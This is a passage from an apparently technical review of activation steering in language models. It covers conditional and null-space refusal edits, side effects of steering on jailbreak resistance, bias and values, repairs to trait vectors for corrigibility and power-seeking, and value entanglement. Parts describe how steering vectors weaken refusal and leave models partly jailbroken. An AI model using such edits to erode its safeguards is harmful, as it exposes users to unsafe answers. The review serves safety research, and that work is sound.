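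The team also made a very broad value edit, aimed at giving better answers to moral dilemmas. Accuracy barely changed in Qwen and rose by up to 21 points in Llama. In Llama, CAA and ACE also reduced intrinsic hallucination, but they increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. An edit aimed at something as general as "morality" may therefore miss behaviour that most people consider part of it.

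Two edits with the same target can also have opposite side effects. PCA and CAA both substantially reduced extrinsic hallucination in Llama, but PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA increased it. Side effects therefore depend on how the editor computes and applies the direction, as well as on the level chosen for the target.

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause. On this hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts share parts of the activation space and moving one disturbs others. They say their experiments don't establish this. Testing it would require isolating the overlapping components and showing that the steering direction acts on them. Still, the opposite political shifts fit accidental overlap better than a shared association in the training text, which should push different models the same way.

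### Applying the edit only when a condition is met

Conditional steering, or CAST, turns a broad edit on only when the activation h is similar enough to its projection onto the condition vector c. The measure is cosine similarity, which here works out to

|h · c| ÷ (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The edit acts when this value exceeds a threshold θ, so the test depends only on the angle between the activation and the condition vector. In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a smooth function to make the results more predictable. A search over labelled prompts sets the layer and the threshold, and may reverse the comparison so that the edit acts below the threshold. Once a prompt meets the condition, the edit stays on for the rest of the answer.

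Lee and colleagues build the two vectors from different data. For the refusal vector, they pair 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings to refusals or compliant answers, and average the activations over those openings only. For the condition vector, they average over every token of the prompt. An editor can therefore reuse one refusal vector with many conditions, including negative ones such as "refuse anything that is not about legal advice".

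The switch also limits coverage. If it detects 70 per cent of harmful requests, the other 30 per cent get no protection, however strong the edit is. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports this problem in tests on toxic text. CAST's switch often failed to turn on, especially in Gemma 2 2B, so CAST reduced toxicity only a little, though it didn't harm the model's abilities. But in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy and fluency.

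Siu and colleagues added CAST's switch to all five of their methods and dropped the filter that rejects disruptive edits. For refusal, these conditional edits were as effective as unfiltered edits without a switch, and their entanglement was close to that of filtered edits. For hallucination, conditional edits were usually the most effective and added only a little entanglement. But in Llama, conditional edits against intrinsic hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken, much more biased and worse at moral judgement.

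The switch did poorly for bias. Siu and colleagues say it turned on too often because bias prompts resemble the everyday Alpaca instructions used to calibrate its condition. The calibration scores only partly support this. In Gemma, the conditions for implicit bias had F1 scores as low as 0.76, but in Llama all five scored at least 0.96, so they distinguished the two kinds of prompt well. The question format may also be a cause. BBQ questions are multiple-choice, as are most of the reasoning, moral and political tests, while Alpaca instructions are free-form. A switch calibrated to separate BBQ from Alpaca could therefore turn on for any multiple-choice question.

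*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme failure, in tests that compared CAST with its own method. With CAST set to make models refuse harmful requests, all three models tested scored zero on both mathematics benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to CAST's switch, which apparently misclassified maths problems as harmful requests. Yet the same models answered 76 to 94 per cent of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts, close to their unedited rates. In these tests, unfamiliar inputs caused more trouble than harmless requests that looked dangerous. Including mathematics among the harmless calibration prompts might have fixed this error, but an editor can't anticipate every kind of input.

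### Making the change vanish on harmless inputs

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off switch with a change that depends on the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix learned from examples. For harmless prompts, Δh should be zero, and for harmful ones it should equal the refusal direction r.

To meet the first requirement, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H and require that

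ΔH = 0

This is the null-space constraint. It means that every row of Δ is perpendicular to every harmless activation in the sample. To enforce it, they write Δ as a product MP, where M is free to vary and P is a projection that deletes whatever harmless activations contain. They find P from the eigenvectors of the matrix HHᵀ. If x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

xᵀHHᵀx = ‖Hᵀx‖² = 0

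so x is perpendicular to all the harmless activations. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the projection is P = UUᵀ, and PH = 0 whatever M is.

The remaining freedom in M serves the second requirement. If the columns of K are harmful activations and every column of R is the refusal direction, Sheng and colleagues choose M to minimise

‖MPK − R‖² + β‖MP‖²

The second term discourages large matrices that would fit the examples too closely. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradual training.

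As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose that harmless activations vary only in their first coordinate, so P keeps only the second. P projects a harmful request at (3, 2) to (0, 2), which M maps to the full refusal direction. A disguised request at (3, 0.5) gets only a quarter of that push, and one at (3, 0) gets none. Partial orthogonalisation protects a single direction, whereas this constraint protects the whole space that harmless activations occupy. But a disguised request that lies entirely within that space escapes both.

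With enough varied prompts, harmless activations have some component in nearly every direction, so few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. The change on harmless inputs is then no longer exactly zero, and it is small only for inputs that resemble the sample.

The table compares the unedited models with three edits: the refusal direction added to every input, CAST and AlphaSteer. "Attacks resisted" is the average over seven kinds of jailbreak, and the XSTest row gives the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

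| Model and measure | Unedited | Every input | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacks resisted | 48.0 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 92.4 | 4.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks resisted | 20.6 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, XSTest | 97.2 | 71.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 96.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
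| Gemma 2 9B, attacks resisted | 24.7 | 99.4 | 73.0 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest | 82.0 | 6.0 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 79.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.0 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection of the unrestricted edit and nearly all of the unedited models' usefulness. It resisted at least 88 per cent of attempts in every case except one kind of attack on Llama, where it resisted 63 per cent. Most of these disguised requests must therefore have differed enough from harmless prompts for the matrix to act on them. Sheng and colleagues did not test the method on large reasoning models.

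An edit can still cause damage near its target that doesn't show up in results on general benchmarks. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 harmful prompts that particular models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. Each prompt has 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the harmful request, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent context. The two scores are the share of harmful prompts, including the original, that the edited model refuses and the share of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse.

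Canesse and colleagues applied the test to CAST, AlphaSteer and two other steering methods on four models. Some edits corrected the harmful variants well but made the models refuse many of the harmless neighbours, even where MMLU accuracy barely changed. MMLU questions look nothing like harmful requests, so a switch or a null-space constraint can preserve MMLU accuracy and still fail on requests close to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

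### Removing the part of a vector that weakens safety

Some edits weaken refusal even though they target unrelated traits. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (March 2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness. They then counted how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. Depending on the trait and the model, the rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points without a jailbreak, but for some traits it often exceeded 30 points with either of two simple jailbreak templates.

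The direction of a trait's vector predicted its effect on safety well, though the trait's name did not. Li and colleagues computed each vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction. Under one jailbreak template, the more a vector pointed away from refusal, the less safe it made the model, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relation. The reported statistics imply that each correlation is based on only about nine vectors.

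This result is compatible with the finding by Ong and colleagues that similarity between steering directions does not predict side effects, because Li and colleagues chose their refusal direction from many candidates as the one that best controlled refusal in a validation test. That direction is therefore a rough estimate of the readout w, and the similarity approximates the product v · w, which determines how strongly an edit acts on refusal.

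To test whether overlap with this direction caused the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted the refusal component from each trait vector before steering. This reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only 15 to 25 per cent in the larger models and 11 per cent in the smallest. This one component therefore contributes less than the strong correlation implies. Li and colleagues suggest that other refusal directions also contribute, or that later layers restore the removed component.

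Two members of the same group proposed a better repair in August 2026. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which component to remove. (They also call their method CAST, for "Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering", but it has no connection with conditional steering.) For a trait vector v, they search for a direction b of length one and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

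v* = v − (b · v) b

The search minimises a safety loss under two constraints. The new vector must change the model's text in nearly the same way as the original when the trait is relevant, and it must not raise refusals of harmless prompts. The safety loss compares how likely the steered and unsteered models are to use words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", at the start of an answer to a harmful request. The weight on each constraint rises whenever the current vector violates it and falls when the vector satisfies it.

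Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by people), power-seeking and self-awareness, which are all broad targets. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, averaged over these traits and seven attack conditions. The last row gives the average change the repaired vector made to the trait, as a percentage of the change the original made.

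| Vector used | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original trait vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Effect on the trait kept | 105% | 88% | 113% |

The repair recovered 93 per cent of the lost safety in Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. It also worked against three kinds of attack that were not used in the search. Across all the strengths and attacks tested, the average rate of unsafe answers was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered model's, compared with up to 47.7 points for the original vectors.

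The main drawback was a few more false refusals. The repair raised the false refusal rate by at most half a point on everyday instructions, and by up to 4.2 points on XSTest compared with the original vectors. The XSTest rate was never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. Power-seeking and the other traits also became harder to induce in Qwen 2.5 14B, where positive steering kept only about 75 per cent of its effect.

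The constraints were essential. Without the limit on false refusals, the corrigibility vector in Llama raised them 13 points above the unsteered rate. Without either constraint, it raised them by 50 points and reversed the intended effect on the trait. Removing more directions did not help much. In a test on one Qwen vector, removing two directions cut unsafe answers by a further 2 points but more than halved the effect on the trait.

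Qwen became safer than it was originally, which suggests that the method does more than remove a harmful component. The safety loss keeps falling even after the steered model becomes more likely to refuse than the unsteered one, so the search favours vectors that strengthen refusal. To keep refusal unchanged, an editor would have to penalise changes in both directions.

The repair also protects only the behaviours named in its constraints, which cover unsafe answers and false refusals. A trait vector could still make the model more sycophantic or change its political answers. Further constraints could cover those behaviours, but each would need its own examples and make it harder for the search to preserve the intended effect. Activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a direction, is another way to contain edits to a model's whole character.

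## Steering one human value and measuring the others

Li and Kasneci included refusal among the things their repaired vector must not change. An editor steering a human value can't hold every other value fixed in this way, because human values are related. People who care a lot about their friends' welfare tend to care about fairness to strangers too, so a model that moved a long way on the first and not at all on the second would hold an odd version of both. Siu and colleagues counted any change outside the target as entanglement, which suits safety behaviours better than values. In studies that steer one value and measure the others, values rarely move alone. Some steering methods move them roughly as psychological theory predicts, and some move them with little pattern.

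### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of these studies refer to the theory of basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, using questionnaire data from 20 countries. The theory arranges ten values in a circle so that neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values tend to conflict, because acting on one makes it harder to act on the other.

| Group | Basic values | Opposing group |
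|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | conservation |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | self-transcendence |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Benevolence is concern for people close to oneself, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature.

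A later version of the theory splits several of these values and adds others, such as humility and "face" (one's public image). Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a 20-value version and turned the circle into numbers. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so two values that are k steps apart have an expected similarity of

T = cos(k × 18°)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Dependability, which is part of benevolence, means being a reliable member of one's group. Steering towards it should raise caring, its neighbour, and lower achievement, its opposite. The steering should have little effect on concern for a stable society, which is five steps away.

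The circle describes how values vary among people, and even human answers fit it only approximately. An editor can use it to predict shifts in other values, but not to decide which of those shifts are acceptable.

### Seventeen values and a causal graph

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to learn the expected movements from the models themselves. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions on 17 values from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires. They scored each answer +1, 0 or −1, and a value's score was the average over its questions.

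The experiments changed the models' answers in two ways. The first was a role prompt that gave the model an invented name, gender, job and personality type. There were 125 of these roles, including 25 kept for testing. The second was to multiply one autoencoder feature by 100, using the 25 features in each model that were most active on the words "your values" in the prompt.

The 100 training roles and an empty role, each combined with 25 features, gave 2,525 sets of scores. A standard algorithm used these scores to infer a causal graph by checking which values remained statistically related when others were held constant. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. Kang and colleagues then tested the graph on new roles and new questions. When a role or feature changed a value, they counted how often the values downstream of it in the graph also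 changed, and how often the remaining values did.

| Model and method | Average number of values steered | Downstream values that changed | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 14.6 | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma, features | 4.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Llama, role prompts | 7.7 | 57% | 47% |
| Llama, features | 4.2 | 74% | 46% |

Kang and colleagues conclude from the first column that features are more precise than role prompts, but the last column supports this much less. When a feature changed a given value, each value not downstream of it in the graph still changed about half the time, nearly as often as under a role prompt.

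The two columns can be reconciled for features if a few features move many values and most move very few. For example, if 20 of the 25 features each moved one value and the other five moved all 17, the average would be 4.2 values per feature. But about four in five of the features that move any particular value would also move all the others. An editor picks a feature because it moves the target value, so the last column is closer to what the editor would experience.

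This explanation does not work for role prompts. If a role changes 14.6 of 17 values on average, the other values should change about 85 per cent of the time, but neither rate for Gemma is above 69 per cent. The count and the rates must therefore come from different measures. Kang and colleagues interpret the count as the number of values that steering changes directly, before any effects spread along the graph.

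The rates also don't measure how large the changes were. A value counted as changed if its score differed at all from the baseline, and the test used only 30 per cent of each value's questions. Some values had little more than 20 questions, so one different answer among six or seven could count as a change. Features may well cause smaller unwanted changes than role prompts, but this measure could not detect that.

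Role prompts such as "energy manager" are a weak baseline, because nobody writes them to change one value. Kang and colleagues also tried instructions that defined a value and told the model to favour or disfavour it. In Gemma, features were better than these instructions at raising values and worse at lowering them, and in Llama it was the other way round. The researchers compared the two methods only on the target value. The features were also not narrow, because they had searched for features connected with "your values" in general.

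In Llama, the graph was a fairly good guide to which values would change. Steering with features changed 74 per cent of downstream values and 46 per cent of the others. In Gemma the difference was only 6 percentage points. The algorithm makes the standard assumption that no hidden cause acts on several values at once. This is doubtful here because a role or a feature may be such a cause, so an arrow in the graph may join two values that merely respond to the same roles.

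Kang and colleagues also compared their graph with one that GPT-4o drew using Schwartz's theory. Their graph predicted the changes better, and they infer that the models' values are organised differently from people's. But the comparison graph came from another language model, not from human answers. Also, several of the 17 dimensions, such as "anxiety disorder" and "breadth of interest", are not values in Schwartz's sense.

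### Methods that follow the circle and methods that don't

Abootorabi and colleagues tested Schwartz's theory more directly. They assembled 26,428 questions covering the 20 values, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that did not. The main experiments used 200 questions per value and compared seven steering methods on the pretrained versions of Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Four of the methods take their direction from where the two kinds of answer lie in activation space: difference of means, a version of it that works through a sparse autoencoder, a rotation towards the direction, and ODESteer, which moves the activation along a curved path in small steps. The other three (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) work from the model's output and look for a change that makes the wanted answer more likely. That change need not resemble the way the model represents the value.

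For each method, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 value vectors from each vector, computed the similarity between every pair, and correlated these similarities with T. The table gives this correlation and the average percentage-point gain on the target value.

| Method | Fit to circle, Qwen | Fit to circle, Llama | Target gain, Qwen | Target gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
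| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Autoencoder version | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 0.11 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

OPT and ODESteer gained almost the same amount on the target in Qwen, but only ODESteer's vectors were clearly related to the circle. Even the best correlation, 0.51, means the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity.

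Similar vectors need not have similar effects, as Ong and colleagues found, so Abootorabi and colleagues also measured behaviour. They steered towards each value b, tested the model on every other value b′, and recorded

transfer from b to b′ = steered accuracy on b′ − unsteered accuracy on b′

They then checked whether transfer fell steadily with distance around the circle, using a score where 1 means a perfectly steady fall and 0 means no pattern. In Qwen, the four activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the three output-based methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. In Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99. The output-based methods scored below zero, so they tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

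In Qwen, the target scores alone gave little reason to prefer ODESteer to OPT. The comparison is less even in Llama, where three of the four activation-based methods gained more than twice as much on the target as any output-based method. A weak edit produces small transfers, and noise can easily change their order because each value has only about 20 test questions, so one answer changes the score by about 5 points. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on the target in Llama and still produced transfers in roughly the predicted order.

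Abootorabi and colleagues describe the successful methods as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but their transfer scores show only relative movement. Before scoring, they subtracted the average effect of each steered value and the average gain of each tested value. Suppose an edit raises neighbouring values by 10 points, unrelated ones by 6 and opposing ones by 2. After the subtraction, these become roughly +4, 0 and −4, although the edit suppressed nothing. The subtraction makes sense for testing the theory, because some directions are stronger than others. But it also removes how far the edit raised all the values, which is important for judging side effects.

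That general rise may be large. In most of the examples, the wanted answer supports a proposal and the other answer opposes it, for instance by saying that it costs too much. So all 20 vectors probably contain some general tendency to agree.

The vectors for neighbouring values could also be similar because they came from similar texts. Annotators could assign several values to one argument, and neighbouring values probably share more arguments than distant ones. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the fit for difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 in Llama. The gap between the two groups of methods remained. But only about half of the examples in this check had a single label, so it's still unclear how much of the fit comes from shared labels.

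The fit also weakened after instruction tuning, from 0.46 to 0.24 for difference of means in Qwen and from 0.51 to 0.33 for the autoencoder version. The transfer tests used only pretrained models. Raedler and colleagues' warning about bias steering therefore applies here too, and an editor can't assume that a chat model will show the same orderly transfer.

### Two cultural axes that move together

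A simpler map of values has two axes and comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, authority and trust. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (putting security first) to self-expression. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters along each axis and measured how their values shifted on both.

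Models often answer survey questions evasively, so Dang and colleagues turned ten survey topics into 600 two-option dilemmas. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. They avoided refusals by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two options. They used half of the dilemmas to compute the difference-of-means vectors and the other half for testing.

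Their entanglement ratio divides the movement on the other axis by the movement on the intended one:

E = |change on the other axis| ÷ |change on the intended axis|

The ratio is 0 when an edit moves only its target and 1 when it moves both axes equally. Vectors alone gave ratios of 0.72 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.77 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.81 in Qwen 3 4B. Adding a prompt that described a person from the target country lowered them to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74. Even with the prompt, the ratio for workplace dilemmas stayed at 0.80 or above.

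Dang and colleagues argue that this coupling is "not necessarily an artifact", because the two axes are also correlated among countries, at 0.474. This means that a country one standard deviation higher on one axis is, on average, 0.474 standard deviations higher on the other. A model that copied this pattern would have a ratio of about 0.47. By this rough calculation, the human pattern could account for around 60 per cent of the movement on the other axis in Gemma and Qwen, and about two-thirds in Llama. Only Llama with a prompt came close to the human ratio.

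The calculation assumes that the second axis moved in the direction the human correlation predicts, but the ratio can't be used to check this because it leaves out the sign of both changes. A correlation among countries is also a poor guide to what happens when one person's values change. Countries differ in wealth, history and religion, and any of these could affect both axes.

Part of the coupling between the two axes may come from the survey questions. Views on abortion count towards the traditional axis and views on homosexuality towards the survival axis, although the two subjects are closely related. An edit that made a model more permissive about private life would move both axes, and it would be odd to call that a failure to separate them. An editor who cares about abortion or trust in particular would learn more from the ten topics than from the two axes.

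### Steering a value through its parts

If steering a broad value also changes neighbouring values, an editor might steer several narrower values instead. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using prompts rather than changes to activations. The prompts told the model that it was a person who strongly or slightly values, or rejects, something. A second model ranked each response among reference texts to give a score from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it).

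| Target value | Values named in the prompt instead | Told to reject: directly | Told to reject: through the others | Told to endorse: directly | Told to endorse: through the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | following rules, not upsetting people | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face | power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
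| Humility | conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

When the prompt asked for endorsement, the two approaches differed by less than a point. The large difference came when the prompt asked for rejection of conformity. Models prompted to reject conformity still wrote text that supported it, scoring 4.7, while models prompted to reject its two parts scored −1.7. The parts may be easier to act on, since "rejects following rules" suggests particular behaviour and "rejects conformity" is vaguer.

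In the last two rows, the values raised are the target's neighbours on Schwartz's circle rather than parts of it. Power and security lie on either side of face, and conformity and benevolence lie on either side of humility. Raising both neighbours also raised the value between them, as their positions on the circle would suggest. The neighbours presumably rose too, and probably by more than if the prompt had asked for the target value directly. The comparison scored only the target, so it can't show which method had fewer side effects.

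Conflicts between values also appeared under prompting. When prompted to reject both conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one sharply and left the other nearly unchanged. When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target largely decided the result. For example, a prompt that mildly favoured conformity but strongly favoured universalism could lower conformity.

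None of this shows that adding several narrow vectors would work as well as adding a broad one. Kim and colleagues steered activations in Qwen3-32B with one vector for each of Schwartz's values, but they obtained only limited control and did not test combinations of the vectors. When a prompt includes two values, the model has to work out how they fit together, whereas adding two vectors also adds whatever else each vector contains.

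### When movement in another value is damage

Some side effects of steering a value are easy to judge. An edit can't raise benevolence without changing caring, because caring is part of benevolence. At the other extreme, *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that many models' representations of moral, economic and grammatical value are correlated, although people readily distinguish a good deed from a good sentence. If an edit meant to make a model more ethical also changed its judgement of grammar, anyone would count that as damage.

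Schwartz's circle helps with less obvious cases. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to favour benevolence. Its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They take this as a sign that the model understands benevolence poorly. The theory predicts no rise in security, because security is not next to benevolence on the circle and is at least five steps away in the 20-value version. Benevolence was already GPT-4o's highest value, so a ceiling effect may explain its small gain, but it would not explain the large rise in security.

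For neighbours and opposites, an editor can subtract the movement that human data would predict:

excess = change in other value − β × change in target

Here β is the human slope, such as the 0.474 between the two cultural axes. In Gemma, a shift of one unit on the intended axis came with a shift of 0.77 on the other. If both shifts had the same sign, the excess is about 0.30. This excess is more informative than the full 0.77, but using it assumes that side effects matching the human pattern are harmless, and whether they are depends on what the edit is for.

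A model meant to imitate people from a certain country is more accurate if it matches the correlations between their values. An assistant does not need to match them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, raising the anti-abortion feature also moved answers on immigration. A developer who wanted to change only the answers on abortion would not want this, however common the combination is among voters. Human correlations can also include prejudices that no developer would want to reproduce. For an assistant, β should therefore cover only the movement that the developer would accept on reflection, which may be none for many pairs of values.

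Whether a change in another value is a side effect also depends on the test question. Values conflict in Schwartz's sense when a person has to choose between them. Suppose an editor steers a model towards self-direction and tests it on conformity with two questions: whether an employee should follow a pointless procedure or use their own judgement, and whether to return a library book on time. A model that values self-direction more should change its answer to the first, since giving a value more weight in a conflict is much of what it means to hold it more strongly, but it has no such reason to change its answer to the second. A single conformity score combines both kinds of question, so a fall of 10 points could be entirely appropriate or entirely a side effect.

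Existing tests mostly can't separate these cases. Kang and colleagues used questionnaires that ask about one value at a time, and each dilemma from Dang and colleagues sets the two ends of one topic against each other. An editor would need both kinds of question for each pair of values that matters. With 20 values there are 190 pairs, so it is more practical to test the target's neighbours and opposites in both ways and check the rest only for movement that the theory doesn't predict.

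## The same target specified at three levels of detail

In the prompts that Kim and colleagues tested, naming the parts of a value sometimes worked better than naming the value. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for edits to activations. Its benchmark, SteerEval, specifies each target as an intention, as a way of expressing it, and as an exact form of words. Difference-of-means vectors conveyed the intention and usually the way of expressing it, but almost never produced the exact words. SteerEval doesn't test whether narrow values are hard to edit. Other studies suggest that success depends heavily on how consistently a model represents the target and how thoroughly the editor searches for good settings.

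### Three versions of autonomy

One of SteerEval's personality targets is autonomy, as opposed to dependency. In the "intent" version, the answer only has to express autonomy. In the "manner" version, it has to do so by showing the speaker making their own decisions instead of deferring to others. In the "wording" version, it has to include the term "self-authored".

Suppose someone is asked how they chose a training course. "I like to run my own life" would satisfy the intent version. "I compared three courses and picked one myself" would also satisfy the manner version, and "My study plan is self-authored" would satisfy the wording version. An answer can also contain the term without expressing the value, as in "My manager dislikes self-authored plans, so I let her choose".

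SteerEval covers personality, sentiment and language features, plus an additional set on reasoning patterns. Each domain has eight targets per version, and each target has 70 training questions and 30 test questions. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that matches the target and one that opposes it, keeping the wording as similar as possible. The model also rewrote the questions to invite a quality other than the target. For instance, a question meant to test pride might ask who helped with a project, which invites gratitude.

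GPT-4.1 mini gave the steered model's answers three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives these scores for Gemma-2-9B, both averaged over all four domains and for personality alone. The trained vector comes from RePS, a method that adjusts the vector until the model prefers the matching answers.

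| Method | Intent, all | Manner, all | Wording, all | Intent, personality | Manner, personality | Wording, personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1.15 | 1.12 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt | 2.99 | 3.29 | 3.14 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 2.76 | 2.55 | 0.07 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector | 2.94 | 2.52 | 1.72 | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

The score for difference of means fell from 2.76 on intent targets to 0.07 on wording targets, and the trained vector's fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed near 3. Judge error is unlikely to explain the drop, because the judge's scores agreed with human ratings most closely on the wording targets.

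In personality, the domain closest to values, neither vector did worse on manner than on intent. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of vector scored higher on manner. The unedited models also scored about 0.4 points higher on manner, so the gains from steering were roughly equal at both levels, except with difference of means in Gemma, where the gain fell from 2.5 to 2.1 points. In the other three domains, Gemma's scores fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points between intent and manner.

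### Why the averaged direction could not produce a word

Steering had hardly changed the model that scored 0.07. Xu and colleagues used validation questions to choose the strength for each target. For seven of Gemma's eight personality targets in the wording version, they chose a strength of 1 for difference of means, the lowest in their published settings. The model's fluency and instruction scores also stayed close to those of the unedited model. Apparently no strength made the required words appear often enough to justify the damage it did.

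The vector is poorly suited to this task because it pushes the model in the same direction at every token, while the term "self-authored" is several tokens long and has to appear once, at a suitable point. The training pairs may also be a problem. If the matching and opposite answers differ by one term in up to 100 tokens, averaging over the whole answer leaves little of that difference in the vector.

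The trained vector did better because training can find any push that makes the answer with the term more likely. On Gemma's personality targets, it raised the score for expressing the target from 0.05 to 2.34, while fluency fell from 3.65 to 3.13. In Qwen and Llama, the score reached only 0.8 and 1.0. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that steering a model to end with a fixed sentence can be harder than making a broader change such as writing in lower case.

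This difficulty matters little for narrow value edits. SteerEval keeps the subject, autonomy, the same and restricts how the model may express it. A narrow value edit changes the subject, for example from autonomy in general to a patient's right to refuse treatment, and leaves the model free to choose its words. SteerEval's closest match to a narrower value is the manner version, which steering handled well on personality targets. An editor who needs an exact phrase can ask for it in the prompt.

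### Concept granularity

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for a property of the activations that would explain why some targets are harder to steer than others. Rank-1 steering means steering with a single vector. They studied 20 concepts, including hedging, moralising, a professional tone and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

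For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of prompts, one telling the model to display the concept and one telling it to do the opposite. Robertson and colleagues combined each pair with 100 questions and subtracted the activations, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Averaging such vectors gives an ordinary difference-of-means direction, which steers better when the individual vectors agree, as Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Robertson and colleagues also wanted to know where any disagreement came from, so they compared two averages:

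granularity = γ ÷ A

Here γ is the average cosine similarity between vectors from the same question but different prompt pairs, and A is the average over all pairs of vectors. The ratio is calculated at each layer, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and then averaged over layers. It is close to 1 when vectors from different questions are about as similar as vectors from the same question. It rises when different prompt pairs give similar directions for each question but the direction changes from one question to the next.

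In this invented example, two questions and two prompt pairs give four vectors in a plane. The table lists the vectors' angles for two concepts.

| Concept | Question 1 | Question 2 | γ | A | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0° and 20° | 10° and 30° | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0° and 20° | 60° and 80° | 0.94 | 0.64 | 1.48 |

Within each question, the two vectors are 20 degrees apart for both concepts, so γ is cos 20°, or 0.94. Politeness keeps nearly the same direction in both questions, but fairness rotates by 60 degrees, perhaps because it means equal shares in a question about splitting a bill and ignoring family ties in a question about hiring.

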